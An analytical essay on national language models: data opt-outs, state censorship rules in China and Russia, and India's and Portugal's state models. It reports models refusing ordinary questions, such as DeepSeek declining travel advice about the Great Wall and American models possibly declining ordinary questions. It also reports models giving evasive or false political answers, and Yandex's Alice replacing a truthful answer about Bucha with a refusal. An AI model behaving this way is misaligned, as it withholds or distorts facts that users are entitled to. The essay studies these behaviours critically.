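Apertus and Llama differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of opt-outs. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on Apertus, measured that effect directly in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* They trained two identical models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. One used an English collection of educational web pages, and the other used the same collection without the sites that had opted out. Removing those sites made the collection 8% smaller.

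| Training text | Average on ten general tests |
|---|---|
| Including opted-out sites | 42.5% |
| Without opted-out sites | 42.8% |
| Also without 1,158 news publishers | 42.6% |

Respecting opt-outs had no measurable effect on general knowledge. Removing every known news publisher as well made no difference either, even on questions about political claims and recent changes to Wikipedia.

One reason is that other sites republish the same material. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a passage of 50 consecutive words or word pieces with a *New York Times* page. After the team removed the sites that had opted out, 0.267% still did, so about three-quarters of the overlap remained.

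The opt-outs seemed to matter for some kinds of knowledge. The model trained without sites that had opted out did worse on facts that Wikipedia presents in tables and lists, and on false statements written to fool a model.

In a second experiment, on medical knowledge, Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without opted-out sites and trained it on another 100 billion tokens, with or without opted-out medical pages. Including these pages raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a mixed set about public health and science from 44.5% to 46.9%. In a shorter version, with 100 billion tokens in total, the pages made almost no difference. Opt-outs may therefore lower scores more when training is longer, and Apertus trained on about nine times as much text as the model in the longer experiment.

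The team also wrote 1,000 questions about facts in *New York Times* articles. The model trained on the full collection got 28.9% right, and the other model got 27.5%. Fan and colleagues interpret this as a loss of specific knowledge, but a difference of 14 questions could easily be due to chance.

These results make it unlikely that opt-outs explain Apertus's 16-point deficit to Llama. But the experiments did not test local facts, and opt-outs may matter more there. Many websites repeat what the *New York Times* publishes, but few repeat a report on a village council in Graubünden. If the only newspaper that covers the village opts out, facts about the council may disappear from the training text. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that opt-outs outside English were concentrated in widely used European languages, which probably include three of Switzerland's four national languages.

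The experiments also don't measure the value of text that was never in a public web collection, such as most library books and paywalled newspapers. Norway's Mímir experiment did test such material, but it covered few local facts.

### Facts that the other models lack too

Many local facts are missing from models that did not follow Apertus's data rules as well. Romanou and colleagues looked for region-anchored and region-embedded questions on which 23 models, taken together, did no better than guessing in either the original language or English. They call these questions "knowledge-dark", and they make up 13.6% of the total. Among countries with thousands of such regional questions, the share was highest in two West African ones:

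| Country | Regional questions | Knowledge-dark |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 5,708 | 34.2% |
| Nigeria | 8,406 | 30.0% |
| Ethiopia | 2,013 | 25.3% |
| Paraguay | 2,897 | 17.4% |
| Iran | 7,175 | 16.8% |

Qatar, Israel and Hungary also had shares above 30%, but with fewer than 260 questions each, those figures are much less certain.

Not all of these questions show missing knowledge. On about half of the knowledge-dark questions from Ghana and Nigeria, the models did significantly worse than guessing, so they tended to choose the same wrong answer. They may share a misconception, such as applying a better-known country's custom, or the exam's official answer may be wrong. On the other half, the models' answers look like random guesses, which is better evidence that they never learned the facts.

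Even the best models could therefore learn something from new local text from Ghana and Nigeria. INCLUDE-2.0 tested no Ghanaian or Nigerian model, so it remains untested whether a national model would do better there.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall, came first in 55 of the 91 languages. Another model beat it in the other 36, but the difference was statistically significant in only eight of those. In Turkish, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 94.8% and Gemini 94.3%. In Tangale, another Nigerian language, Mistral 7B scored 34% and Gemini 25%, which is no better than guessing.

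These results show that one global ranking is a poor guide to the best model for a particular language, but they don't show that national models do better. The top models that Romanou and colleagues name for particular languages came from OpenAI, Google and Mistral, and none was a home model for its language. Apertus was the only model in the test from a publicly run national project.

### The case for Apertus on its own terms

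Backers of Apertus mainly want a model that outsiders can audit, that respects the wishes of website owners and that public institutions control. Its score on local facts is less central to their case.

The strongest argument for Apertus is that researchers can audit it. Researchers often suspect that a model has seen a benchmark's questions during training, as with Qwen and the Chinese exams, but they usually can't check because the developer keeps the training data secret. With Apertus, they can search the training text. The team also published versions of the model saved at different points in training, so researchers can study when it learned or forgot a fact.

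The claim to lawful data is more limited. The team checked only the largest websites for opt-outs and treated a site with no robots.txt file as having consented. Copies of opted-out articles on other sites also remained in the text. Still, the team applied opt-outs to text collected before they appeared, while some developers respect an opt-out only from the day it appears. In June 2026, the project's earlier website, the Swiss AI Initiative's *APERTVS.ai*, described Apertus as "built to meet EU AI Act requirements", but the current front page mentions only methods such as respecting opt-outs.

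Public control includes a say in how the model answers disputed questions. The team wrote a charter of 11 principles, such as preventing harm and respecting human agency, and surveyed people about them. More than 90% of those with an opinion agreed with each one. To apply this Swiss charter, however, the team used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to rate how well possible answers followed it.

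A year after its launch, Apertus had passed four million downloads, but weaknesses on important tasks still limited its competitiveness, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* Some of its uses depend more on language than on facts. The canton of Ticino, for example, has a fine-tuned version for in-house translation. An October 2026 article, *Lia Rumantscha*, reported that Apertus had become much better at Romansh, partly thanks to the translation system of the organisation of the same name, the umbrella body for Romansh speakers.

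Openness would also make it easy to test whether Swiss text improves Apertus's knowledge of Switzerland. The court decisions, parliamentary records and Romansh texts that the team left out are public, and so is SwitzerlandQA. The Swiss collection has 6.8 billion tokens, which makes it almost as large as the newspaper archive that doubled a model's score on Swedish facts. It is mainly legal text, so it would probably teach a model more about Swiss law than about everyday life.

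## China and Russia, where the state limits what a model may say

Apertus's developers left out web pages whose owners had opted out, whereas Chinese developers leave out text because the state requires it. Chinese developers must also prevent their models from giving certain answers. This can make a Chinese model less accurate on local facts even if it has learned more of them than a foreign model, because its developer may have trained it not to state some of them, or a filter may block the answer.

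Suppose a Chinese model has learned 85% of the facts about a subject but withholds a third of them. It will give about 57%, while a foreign model that has learned only 70% and withholds none will give all 70%. On an unrestricted subject, the Chinese model would score 15 points higher instead of 13 points lower. The result of a comparison therefore depends on which facts the test covers.

### Chinese facts that the state does not restrict

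*Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) introduced a test of short factual questions in Chinese. They cover diverse subjects, so only some concern China. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives scores on this test and on SimpleQA Verified, a similar one in English:

| Model | Chinese test | English test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (US) | 85.9% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (China) | 84.4% | 57.9% |
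| GPT-5.4 (US) | 76.8% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (US) | 76.4% | 46.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 (China) | 75.9% | 36.9% |
| GLM-5.1 (China) | 75.0% | 38.1% |

DeepSeek trailed Gemini by 18 points in English but by less than two in Chinese. Kimi trailed GPT-5.4 by eight points in English and one in Chinese. The Chinese questions were easier for every model, which leaves less room for large gaps. Still, the pattern matches the MSQA results on Chinese questions.

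Chinese models have a clearer lead on traditional culture. In *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put 629 questions to six Chinese and four American models, with web search and extended reasoning turned off. On average, the Chinese models led by 6.5 points on multiple-choice questions, 10.7 on fill-in-the-blank questions and 16.4 on short-answer questions. The American models did worst on literary classics, poetry and famous people, but were almost as accurate as the Chinese models on history.

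The size of this lead is uncertain. Kimi K2 answered all 600 multiple-choice and fill-in questions correctly, but the questions come from a 2018 university quiz and are public on GitHub, so its training text may have included them. There were only 29 short-answer questions, and the graders were strict, marking Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrong on the origin of the imperial calendar because its answer was too brief.

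American models can also do better than Chinese ones on Chinese law when the task involves more than recall. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models by having them interview a simulated client and then write a legal analysis. On the 264 cases under Chinese law, GPT-5.5 scored 61 out of 100 for legal reasoning, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, scored 50. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, so they had no obvious reason to favour an American model. Doing well on this test requires asking good questions, so general skill may have mattered more than knowledge of Chinese law, as it did when Korean models had to search the web.

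### What China's rules require

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures have required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The measures ban content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, as Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025.

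The regulator also checks how the models answer. Pan and Xu cite a report that special teams audit responses to politically sensitive questions. During a campaign in 2025, the developer Baichuan stopped using "questionable data sources", and two other companies improved the software they use to block political and pornographic content.

A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets out the technical details. Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) lists 31 types of safety risk and covers three stages of a model's development and use:

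1. **Choosing and filtering text.** Developers must check a random sample from each source, such as a website or a dataset. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", they may not use the source at all. They must also filter the text they do use, for example with keywords or classifiers.
2. **Training.** Developers must treat safety as one of the main measures of a model's quality. They can use a bank of risky questions to test and improve the model, and fine-tune it on examples that people have labelled for safety. At least 90% of a sample of its output must contain none of the 31 risks.
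3. **Answering users.** The service must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously seek banned content. It must answer all others.

Some of the risks, such as discrimination and the disclosure of personal information, would count as risks in most countries, but others are political. A draft of the companion standard on training data, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University), also covers criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering content about China, so even a true statement can count as a safety risk.

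Chinese safety tests can also treat a disputed claim as a settled fact. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) includes a multiple-choice question on who has sovereignty over Ren'ai Reef, which both China and the Philippines claim. The evaluators marked DeepSeek-V3's answer as a misjudgment and an older Alibaba model's answer as correct.

### How each rule affects accuracy

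Filtering the training text can prevent a model from learning a fact. The 5% limit could also remove facts that nobody disputes. If a foreign newspaper's archive exceeds the limit because of its political coverage, a developer also loses the paper's articles on Chinese food and architecture. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can leave a fact in the model's parameters but make the model unlikely to state it.

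A service may also have a filter that is separate from the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes tests with and without such a filter, which the company calls its risk control system. The filter reduced unsafe answers from about 15% to 5% for DeepSeek-V3 and from more than 20% to about 10% for R1, but with it on, both models refused about 25% of the test questions. These questions covered many kinds of risk, so the figures do not show how many political facts the filter blocks.

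People who download an open-weight model and run it themselves avoid the company's filter, but not the effects of data filtering and fine-tuning. A test of the downloaded model can therefore give a different result from a test of the company's own chatbot.

The rule on refusals may encourage false or evasive answers. A service must answer any question that is not obviously extreme, so developers have a reason to train the model to give an acceptable reply instead of declining. The standard's accuracy criteria also call for answers that fit "mainstream perception" as well as scientific knowledge.

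### Refusals and false answers about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu measured how often models refuse to answer questions about Chinese politics and how often their answers are wrong. They collected 145 questions from three sources: events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked nine models each question, usually in 100 separate conversations. Seven of the models date from 2023, and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, from 2025.

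| Model | Refusals when asked in Chinese |
|---|---|
| Baichuan (China) | 60% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 32% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 10% |
| Five American models | 0–3% |

Pan and Xu also checked whether answers included the key facts. A correct answer about the journalist Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she was a journalist and had been arrested. DeepSeek's answers missed the key facts entirely about 22% of the time, compared with 8% for Baichuan and 6–10% for the American models whose answers they checked. Baichuan mostly refused, while DeepSeek more often gave an answer that left out or contradicted the facts.

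One Chinese model questioned whether Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist. Another described internet censorship as lawful management and did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. A third described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. Someone who didn't already know about Liu might not notice the mistake.

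All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. A Chinese user therefore can't avoid most of the refusals by switching to English.

Pan and Xu chose questions that were likely to be sensitive, so the one-third refusal rate does not apply to all questions about China. Thirty of the 145 questions were less sensitive, on subjects such as regulations and top leaders, and Chinese models refused those far less often.

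### Does the model lack the fact or withhold it?

A model that refuses a question may not know the answer. Pan and Xu counted a short reply as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, including "I do not know". *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of how models describe political figures in different languages, found that some apparent refusals came from models that did not recognise the person. It separately recorded omissions, such as a description that leaves out human rights or crimes.

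Two comparisons help distinguish censorship from missing knowledge. The first uses the 30 less sensitive questions as a control. If Chinese models refused because they knew little about Chinese politics or were cautious about every subject, they should have refused these questions about as often as the sensitive ones. The second uses questions in English to test whether the models refused because Chinese text contains less about censored events. Chinese models still refused far more often than American ones in English, so gaps in Chinese text cannot account for the whole difference.

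In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models otherwise identical political requests set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. Inability is an unlikely explanation, because a model that can do a task for an invented country should be able to do it for China. The gap also appeared in open-weight models.

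The Chinese models refused requests that could help people organise, even in peaceful support of the government, more often than requests that criticised it. They also refused some criticism that could not help anyone organise, although tests showed that they could tell criticism from organising. In Chinese, they often changed the subject instead of refusing openly, so a count of refusals can understate how much a model withholds from Chinese speakers.

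These methods work better for refusals than for false answers. The model that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist may have learned to avoid the truth, or it may have seen so little about him that it made something up. Censors have deleted so much from the Chinese web that some events barely appear in Chinese training text. Researchers could test which explanation is right by having the model complete a passage about Liu, as Calderon and colleagues did with Wikipedia.

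The experiments also do not prove that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in Pan and Xu's test released before the Interim Measures, refused far less often than the others, which fits that explanation. But it is a single model with academic origins, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that its developers may have had different priorities.

### Whose answers SLAVA counts as correct

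Russia has its own test of national knowledge. Chetvergov, Sharafetdinov and colleagues (2025), in *SLAVA*, describe about 14,000 questions on history, social studies, geography and political science. Most of the team work at the Russian Presidential Academy, a state university that trains officials. They tested 24 models at the end of 2024, so the scores are now history. The table shows three different averages of each model's results, on a scale from 0 to 100:

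| Model | By question format (official ranking) | By subject | By sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B (Alibaba) | 52.4 | 58.8 | 53.5 |
| GigaChat Pro (Sber) | 48.4 | 61.0 | 57.6 |
| YandexGPT Pro (Yandex) | 40.9 | 57.8 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 34.9 | 54.2 | 46.1 |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 32.8 | 52.0 | 47.2 |
| Random answers | 11.6 | 20.0 | 17.5 |

Chetvergov and colleagues conclude that a Chinese model did better than any Russian one. That result depends on giving equal weight to every question format, such as matching items or ordering events. Russia's GigaChat leads when the scores are averaged by subject or by sensitivity. Answer format clearly affected some results, since Google's Gemma 2 27B scored below random guessing while its smaller version came sixth. The foreign models also ran in compressed versions, which may have made them less accurate.

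Filters on the Russian services may have blocked up to 5% of the questions. If GigaChat had answered the blocked questions as well as the rest, its score in the official ranking would have risen to at most 51, still just below Qwen2. More than 88% of SLAVA comes from public question banks for the national school-leaving exam, so the filters may have blocked questions from the state's own exams.

Where the questions come from also determines whose answers count as correct. Chetvergov and colleagues treat approval by the federal education authority as proof that an answer is accurate. They argue that other tests either leave out disputed subjects or reflect another country's point of view on them, and they hope SLAVA will support Russia's "ideological sovereignty". On a disputed question, a model can therefore lose points for an answer that contradicts the Russian state's position.

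Most of the published example questions have undisputed answers. One asks which novel dates from the 1920s or 1930s (Bulgakov's *The Master and Margarita*). Even one from the most sensitive level, which asks who has imposed the most sanctions on Russia, has an uncontroversial answer (the EU and the US). The team rated each question's sensitivity from 1 to 3 but did not report how many have answers that other countries would reject. SLAVA mostly tests what Russian schools teach, so a good score is weak evidence about how a model describes the war in Ukraine.

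Estonia has a test with the opposite purpose. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that the state-sponsored Estonian Language Institute ranked dozens of models by how well they avoid taking positions on subjects that Russia uses in its propaganda. A developer could train a model to do better on one of these tests and worse on the other without changing its knowledge.

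### Russian chatbots and the war in Ukraine

In 2024, Russian chatbots tended to avoid questions about the war in Ukraine. Valery Fadeyev, the head of the presidential human rights council, complained that assistants from Yandex and VKontakte would not discuss the status of Donetsk and Luhansk or the massacre of civilians in Bucha, while ChatGPT would, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024). *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) found that GigaChat changed the subject when asked about the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. YandexGPT was also evasive about Hunter Biden, the son of the former US president.

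By January 2026, Yandex's assistant Alice was answering questions about the war in Ukraine when asked in Russian, but mostly with the Kremlin's version of events. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) describes an EU-funded test that put seven questions about the war to six chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian. One question was whether Ukraine had staged the Bucha massacre. Two people scored the 126 answers. In Russian, Alice refused no questions and supported Kremlin propaganda in six of its seven answers. It refused six of the seven questions in English.

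Samokhodskyi also recorded Alice writing a truthful answer about Bucha and then replacing it with a refusal. The question was in English, according to Nilsson-Julien (2026) in *Russia's war in Ukraine*. This is unusually direct evidence that a chatbot withheld a fact, because the correct answer was briefly on the screen.

With only seven questions per language, one different answer changes a score by 14 points. Wording can also have a large effect. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested Google's Gemma and three versions adapted to other languages on Russian narratives about the war. When the questions were in Russian, switching from an expert style to a conversational one moved the Bulgarian version's score by almost 90 points. Alice's rate could therefore be quite different with other questions, although six out of seven is hard to dismiss as chance.

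GigaChat may be less restricted. In an informal check, Iva, a contributor to an online forum, put 21 politically sensitive questions to GigaChat 3 in Russian and found three refusals and three answers with a pro-Russian bias. GPT-4o also gave three biased answers. On 21 questions about China, Alibaba's Qwen3 gave 19 answers that favoured the Communist Party, in English as well as Chinese. Iva ran neither model through its developer's own service, so the bias in Qwen's answers probably came from its training. Anthropic's Claude wrote the questions and judged the answers, so the exact counts deserve little weight.

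### Foreign models have biases too

Defenders of national models can reply that no model is neutral, and good evidence supports this. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) found that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, names GPT-4o and Claude Opus as examples. The likely cause is the presence of Chinese state media in the Chinese training text. A government can therefore influence a foreign model without regulating its developer.

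The same thing may happen in Russian. In Samokhodskyi's test, DeepSeek supported Russian propaganda in two of its seven Russian answers, but in none of its English or Ukrainian ones. For example, it called Ukraine's Maidan revolution a "coup" in Russian. Russia does not regulate DeepSeek, so the model may have picked up this wording from Russian text.

Samokhodskyi found that American models had a different weakness, presenting well-documented facts as a matter of opinion in 5–19% of their answers. When asked who had provoked the war, Grok replied that it "depends on one's perspective". American developers also decide what their models refuse, which can lead a model to decline ordinary questions. Claude Opus 4.7 may have done this with the Chinese questions in MSQA.

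These biases appear to be much smaller than those of the Chinese models and Alice on the subjects tested. American models refused at most 3% of Pan and Xu's questions about Chinese politics, and the four in Samokhodskyi's test answered 86–95% of the questions about the war correctly. However, both tests cover subjects that are sensitive in China or Russia, so they don't measure how often American models leave out facts that embarrass the United States or their own developers. Measuring that would require a similar set of questions about America.

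### Which local facts suffer

A Chinese model is a good choice for classical poetry, literature and traditional customs, which the rules mostly don't restrict. The best Chinese and American models are about equal on ordinary short facts. Russian models from 2024 were also competitive on school history and geography. A country's own model may be better at giving the state's official positions, which is useful to a student who needs the answer an examiner will accept.

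Chinese models are a poor choice for questions about protests, dissidents or censorship, and Alice is a poor choice for questions about the war in Ukraine. Foreign models do much better on the best-known cases, which the world's press has covered, but they may do no better on a small protest in a provincial town. Local posts may be the only record of it, and if censors delete them before anyone copies them, no developer can train on them.

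Restrictions can also affect questions that do not seem political. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong. A test of tourist facts would count the refusal as a wrong answer.

People may be unable to use a foreign model even where it is more accurate. China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023, and Western sanctions and company policies limit access from Russia. For many people in both countries, the practical alternative to a domestic chatbot is a foreign open-weight model that they or someone else can run locally.

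## India, Portugal and the other reasons for a national model

Governments that face no sanctions also worry about losing access to foreign AI. India and Portugal released state-funded models in 2026, and officials in both countries presented them as a way to depend less on others. Published tests give little reason to think these models are more accurate about their own countries than the best foreign models are, so the main arguments for them are not about local knowledge.

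### India's many models

*Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the IndiaAI Mission received the equivalent of $1.2 billion in public money in 2024. The mission selects teams and gives them subsidised computing power and help with research expenses, rather than backing a single national model.

IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) reports that the mission released models from two of these teams in November 2026. EKA-1, from Soket Labs, covers English and all 22 "scheduled" languages in India's constitution. Soket's chief executive said it was tailored to Indian banking, financial services and cybersecurity. Dhīr, from ZenteiQ, is small enough to run offline on a phone and works from documents the user supplies. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top official, said that such models strengthen India's technological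 and strategic autonomy.

On 26 November, Krishnan launched Chariot-1, a language model and a speech model that Chariot Artificial Intelligence trained from scratch. The developer was one of the first four teams that the IndiaAI Mission selected. The speech model reads text aloud in English and ten Indian languages. According to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), the ministry wants models that meet India's "unique technological, linguistic and societal requirements".

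Sarvam, a startup in Bengaluru, has trained models with 30 and 105 billion parameters from scratch. The models' tokenizer covers all 22 of India's scheduled languages, according to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil model. In July 2026, Sarvam announced Epoch Builder, a platform for banks, government departments and others that want to build their own models. It offers two more models, with 7 and 70 billion parameters, and collections of text on Indian law, governance and finance. ANI's *Sarvam AI Launches Epoch Builder for India-Centric AI Models* (2026) reports that the company wants to reduce dependence on overseas models.

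The results announced for Chariot-1 concern efficiency and language, not knowledge of facts about India. Sarvam reports its models' performance in 22 languages, but a score on a Hindi test measures knowledge of India only if the questions are about India.

*MILU* (2024) tested 45 models in 11 Indian languages on general subjects, such as science, and on subjects with more Indian content, such as law and the humanities. GPT-4o had the highest average. Models generally did worse on the subjects with more Indian content. Six Indian adaptations of Llama 2 7B, tested in Hindi or Kannada, scored from 0.3 points below the original to 3.2 points above it. The Thai and Nordic adaptations of Llama 3 had similarly small effects.

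Those Indian models are now far out of date, and Sarvam and Chariot trained their new models from scratch, so the result may not apply to them. MILU is public, so it would be easy to check by running the new models and a current frontier model on its law and humanities questions.

### Portugal's Amália

Portugal funded one model, Amália. Sixty researchers from public universities and research centres worked on it for 18 months, and Prime Minister Luís Montenegro presented it on 1 July 2026. *Governo lança Amália, modelo linguagem aberto de IA para "soberania digital"* (Amado, 2026) reports that the project received €5.5 million from Portugal's Recovery and Resilience Plan and that the government will add €1.5 million for a second phase, which runs until 2027.

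Montenegro said the investment would give Portugal more autonomy and sovereignty and less dependence. The Portuguese Government's *LLM AMALIA shows Portugal's potential* (2026) also mentions local knowledge, describing the model as "adapted to the Portuguese language, legal context, and reality". Amália is a component for other software, not a consumer chatbot. The Next Web's *Portugal open-sources Amália, its first national AI model* lists a teaching assistant, a guide to museums and monuments, a citizens' helpdesk and decision support for the navy among the planned uses. A museum guide would need many facts that are recorded mainly in local sources.

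In *AMALIA Technical Report*, Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues (2026) describe building the text version of AMALIA from EuroLLM-9B by changing the last phase of its pretraining. The new mixture had about 107 billion tokens. Most came from EuroLLM's training text and from long documents and computer code, and 5.8 billion came from Arquivo.pt, Portugal's national web archive.

The archive files took up 195 terabytes before filtering. The team removed pages from addresses ending in .br, to keep out Brazilian Portuguese, along with duplicates and low-quality pages. This left about two-thirds as much text as the newspaper archive that doubled a model's score on Swedish facts. But the Portuguese archive made up only 5% of Amália's training mixture, compared with 70% for the newspaper articles in the Swedish model's. In the experiments with invented biographies, models stored far fewer facts when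 the biographies were mixed with unrelated text, so Amália may have learned much less from its archive than the Swedish model did.

### Good European Portuguese, average exam results

Simplício and colleagues tested Amália against other open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, but not against a frontier model. These are some of the results for the chat versions:

| Model | School exams, multiple choice | School exams, written answers | Use of European Portuguese |
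|---|---|---|---|
| Amália 9B (Portugal) | 68.4 | 66.0 | 95.9 |
| EuroLLM-9B (Europe) | 55.2 | 56.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (US) | 66.7 | 53.8 | 27.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B (US) | 81.3 | 76.6 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-8B (China) | 82.8 | 77.3 | 18.9 |

Amália scored 13 points higher than EuroLLM on multiple-choice questions from Portugal's national secondary-school exams, but 14 points lower than Qwen3-8B, a slightly smaller Chinese model. The six subjects are Portuguese, history, geography, mathematics, biology and philosophy, so the score only partly measures knowledge of Portugal. Scores by subject would show whether Amália does better on Portuguese history than on mathematics.

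Amália's improvement over EuroLLM doesn't show how much the archive text helped, because the team also fine-tuned the model on new examples. The last stage of fine-tuning, which trained the model to prefer better answers, raised its exam score from 63.1 to 68.4 without any new archive text.

The last column measures how well each model kept to European Portuguese. The team asked each model to reply in it and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether the replies were closer to European or Brazilian Portuguese. Amália did best, while Qwen, despite its exam results, mostly used Brazilian forms.

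Amália's model card, amalia-llm's *AMALIA 9B 0626 SFT*, warns against using the model as the only source of facts and recommends connecting it to suitable documents. The model's knowledge ends in June 2024, two years before the launch.

### A test that leaves out the country's name

*CLARIN-PT-LDB* (Silva, Gomes and Branco, 2026), by another Portuguese team, tests local facts more directly. Nine undergraduates proposed questions that one Portuguese person might ask another, and other annotators chose 327 of them. The questions, such as which bridge is the longest or which city is the northernmost, never mention Portugal, so a model can also get one wrong by answering about another country.

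Silva and colleagues used the test to compare two sizes of Gervásio, their own fine-tuned version of Llama, with the original models. These scores come from their online leaderboard, PORTULAN CLARIN's *CLARIN-PT-LDB*:

| Model | Correct answers out of 327 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B | 130 | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 25.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 51 | 15.6% |
| Gervásio 8B | 37 | 11.3% |
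| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 9.8% |

The larger Gervásio's lead of 46 questions is too big to be chance, though the smaller one's lead of five could be. But the larger model may not store more facts about Portugal than Llama does. Llama could reasonably answer "Brasília" when asked in Portuguese for "the capital", and fine-tuning on European Portuguese may only have made Gervásio more likely to answer about Portugal. This would help the larger model more than the smaller one because it already stored more facts about Portugal before fine-tuning. Adding "in Portugal" to the same questions would distinguish between the two explanations.

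A Portuguese user who doesn't name the country gets better answers whatever the cause. But if the cause is the assumed country, a line in the chatbot's instructions saying the user is in Portugal might achieve much of the same improvement at almost no cost.

The group that built Gervásio also wrote and ran the test, so the result is not independent. The published scores don't include Amália or any frontier model. Anyone can submit a model from Hugging Face, which hosts Amália, so the missing scores would be easy to add.

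### What governments want besides facts

Bondarenko and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that national models outperform global ones on local tests, and gave Brazil and Albania as examples. Supporting that claim today would require tests that include current frontier models.

Many of the stated reasons for building a national model have nothing to do with facts. Gordon (2026) finds in *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice* that European governments mostly want to keep personal data at home, while those in the Middle East and much of Asia want a domestic industry. Governments of smaller economies fear that a foreign supplier could cut them off. In Lusa's *Sovereign LLM 'Amália' débuts Wednesday* (2026), Paulo Dimas, who heads Portugal's Centre for Responsible AI, gave language, culture and data as the reasons for Amália.

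**Language and speech.** The results for European Portuguese are good evidence for this reason, because they compare Amália with foreign models on the skill its backers want. National training isn't always necessary, since Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 88.3 without it. It isn't always sufficient either, since the small Gervásio scored 24.7, slightly below Llama. For speech, the best evidence would be blind ratings by native speakers of each language. The announcement of Chariot-1 listed the languages it speaks but didn't compare it with foreign speech services.

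AI companies usually charge by the token, so the cost of a word is the number of tokens in it multiplied by the price per token. Chariot's developers created a shared alphabet, IndicShift, that uses 350 letters to represent 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts. They report that it needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens for Indian text than OpenAI's tokenizer. If a word takes five tokens in the foreign model and two in Chariot-1, the word costs 60% less in Chariot-1 at the same price per token. But if the foreign company charges less than 40% as much per token, its model is still cheaper.

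Buyers therefore need to compare the total cost of processing the same documents equally well. IndicShift is also open source, so foreign developers can adopt it. That would help Indian users but remove this reason for choosing an Indian model.

**Control of citizens' data.** Montenegro said that Amália would help protect the often sensitive data that the state collects. That protection depends mostly on where the model runs and who can read the questions and answers. A ministry that runs a downloaded Chinese or American model on its own machines can keep the data as private as it could with Amália. It would have less control if it ran Amália on a foreign company's servers. An audit of the whole service, including its logs and backups, would be better evidence of privacy than the nationality of the model's developers.

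Still, a national project may make local hosting more likely by giving public bodies a model, technical support and a reason to use it. Bondarenko and colleagues describe a Swedish hospital group that tested the Nordic model GPT-SW3 on tasks such as summarising medical records. The group's strategic director valued having complete control over the model.

**Skills and industry.** Training a model gives researchers experience they could not get by buying access to one. The results include IndicShift and Chariot's method for training three sizes of model together, which Chariot reports was 62% faster than training them separately. To judge this benefit, a government could track whether the researchers stay in the country and whether companies build products on the model, and estimate what the same money would have achieved in other research.

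Use of Amália was modest at first. Hugging Face counted 837 downloads of one version in a month, though one download can serve a whole ministry. In September 2026, a Portuguese minister said the government planned to bring a prototype to public-service counters, according to Jornal Económico's *Modelo de IA Amália vai ter capacidades adicionais para ajudar no atendimento* (2026). How often staff use it there and whether it helps them will be better evidence than downloads.

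### When a foreign supplier withdraws a model

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned 19 days later, on 1 July, as Lawfare described in October. Supporters of sovereign AI had warned that a decision in Washington could make leading models unavailable in this way.

Montenegro presented Amália on the day the models came back, but the timing was a coincidence. He had announced the project in November 2024, according to Ledo's opinion article *Amália*. The Indian mission also predates the withdrawal. After June, officials and developers in both countries spoke of autonomy and dependence in general terms, much as they had before. Pak-Sun Ting, founder of the Hong Kong company Votee AI, described the fear more directly, telling Gordon that because AI has become essential, "you don't want to be tethered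 to anybody else who can turn it off".

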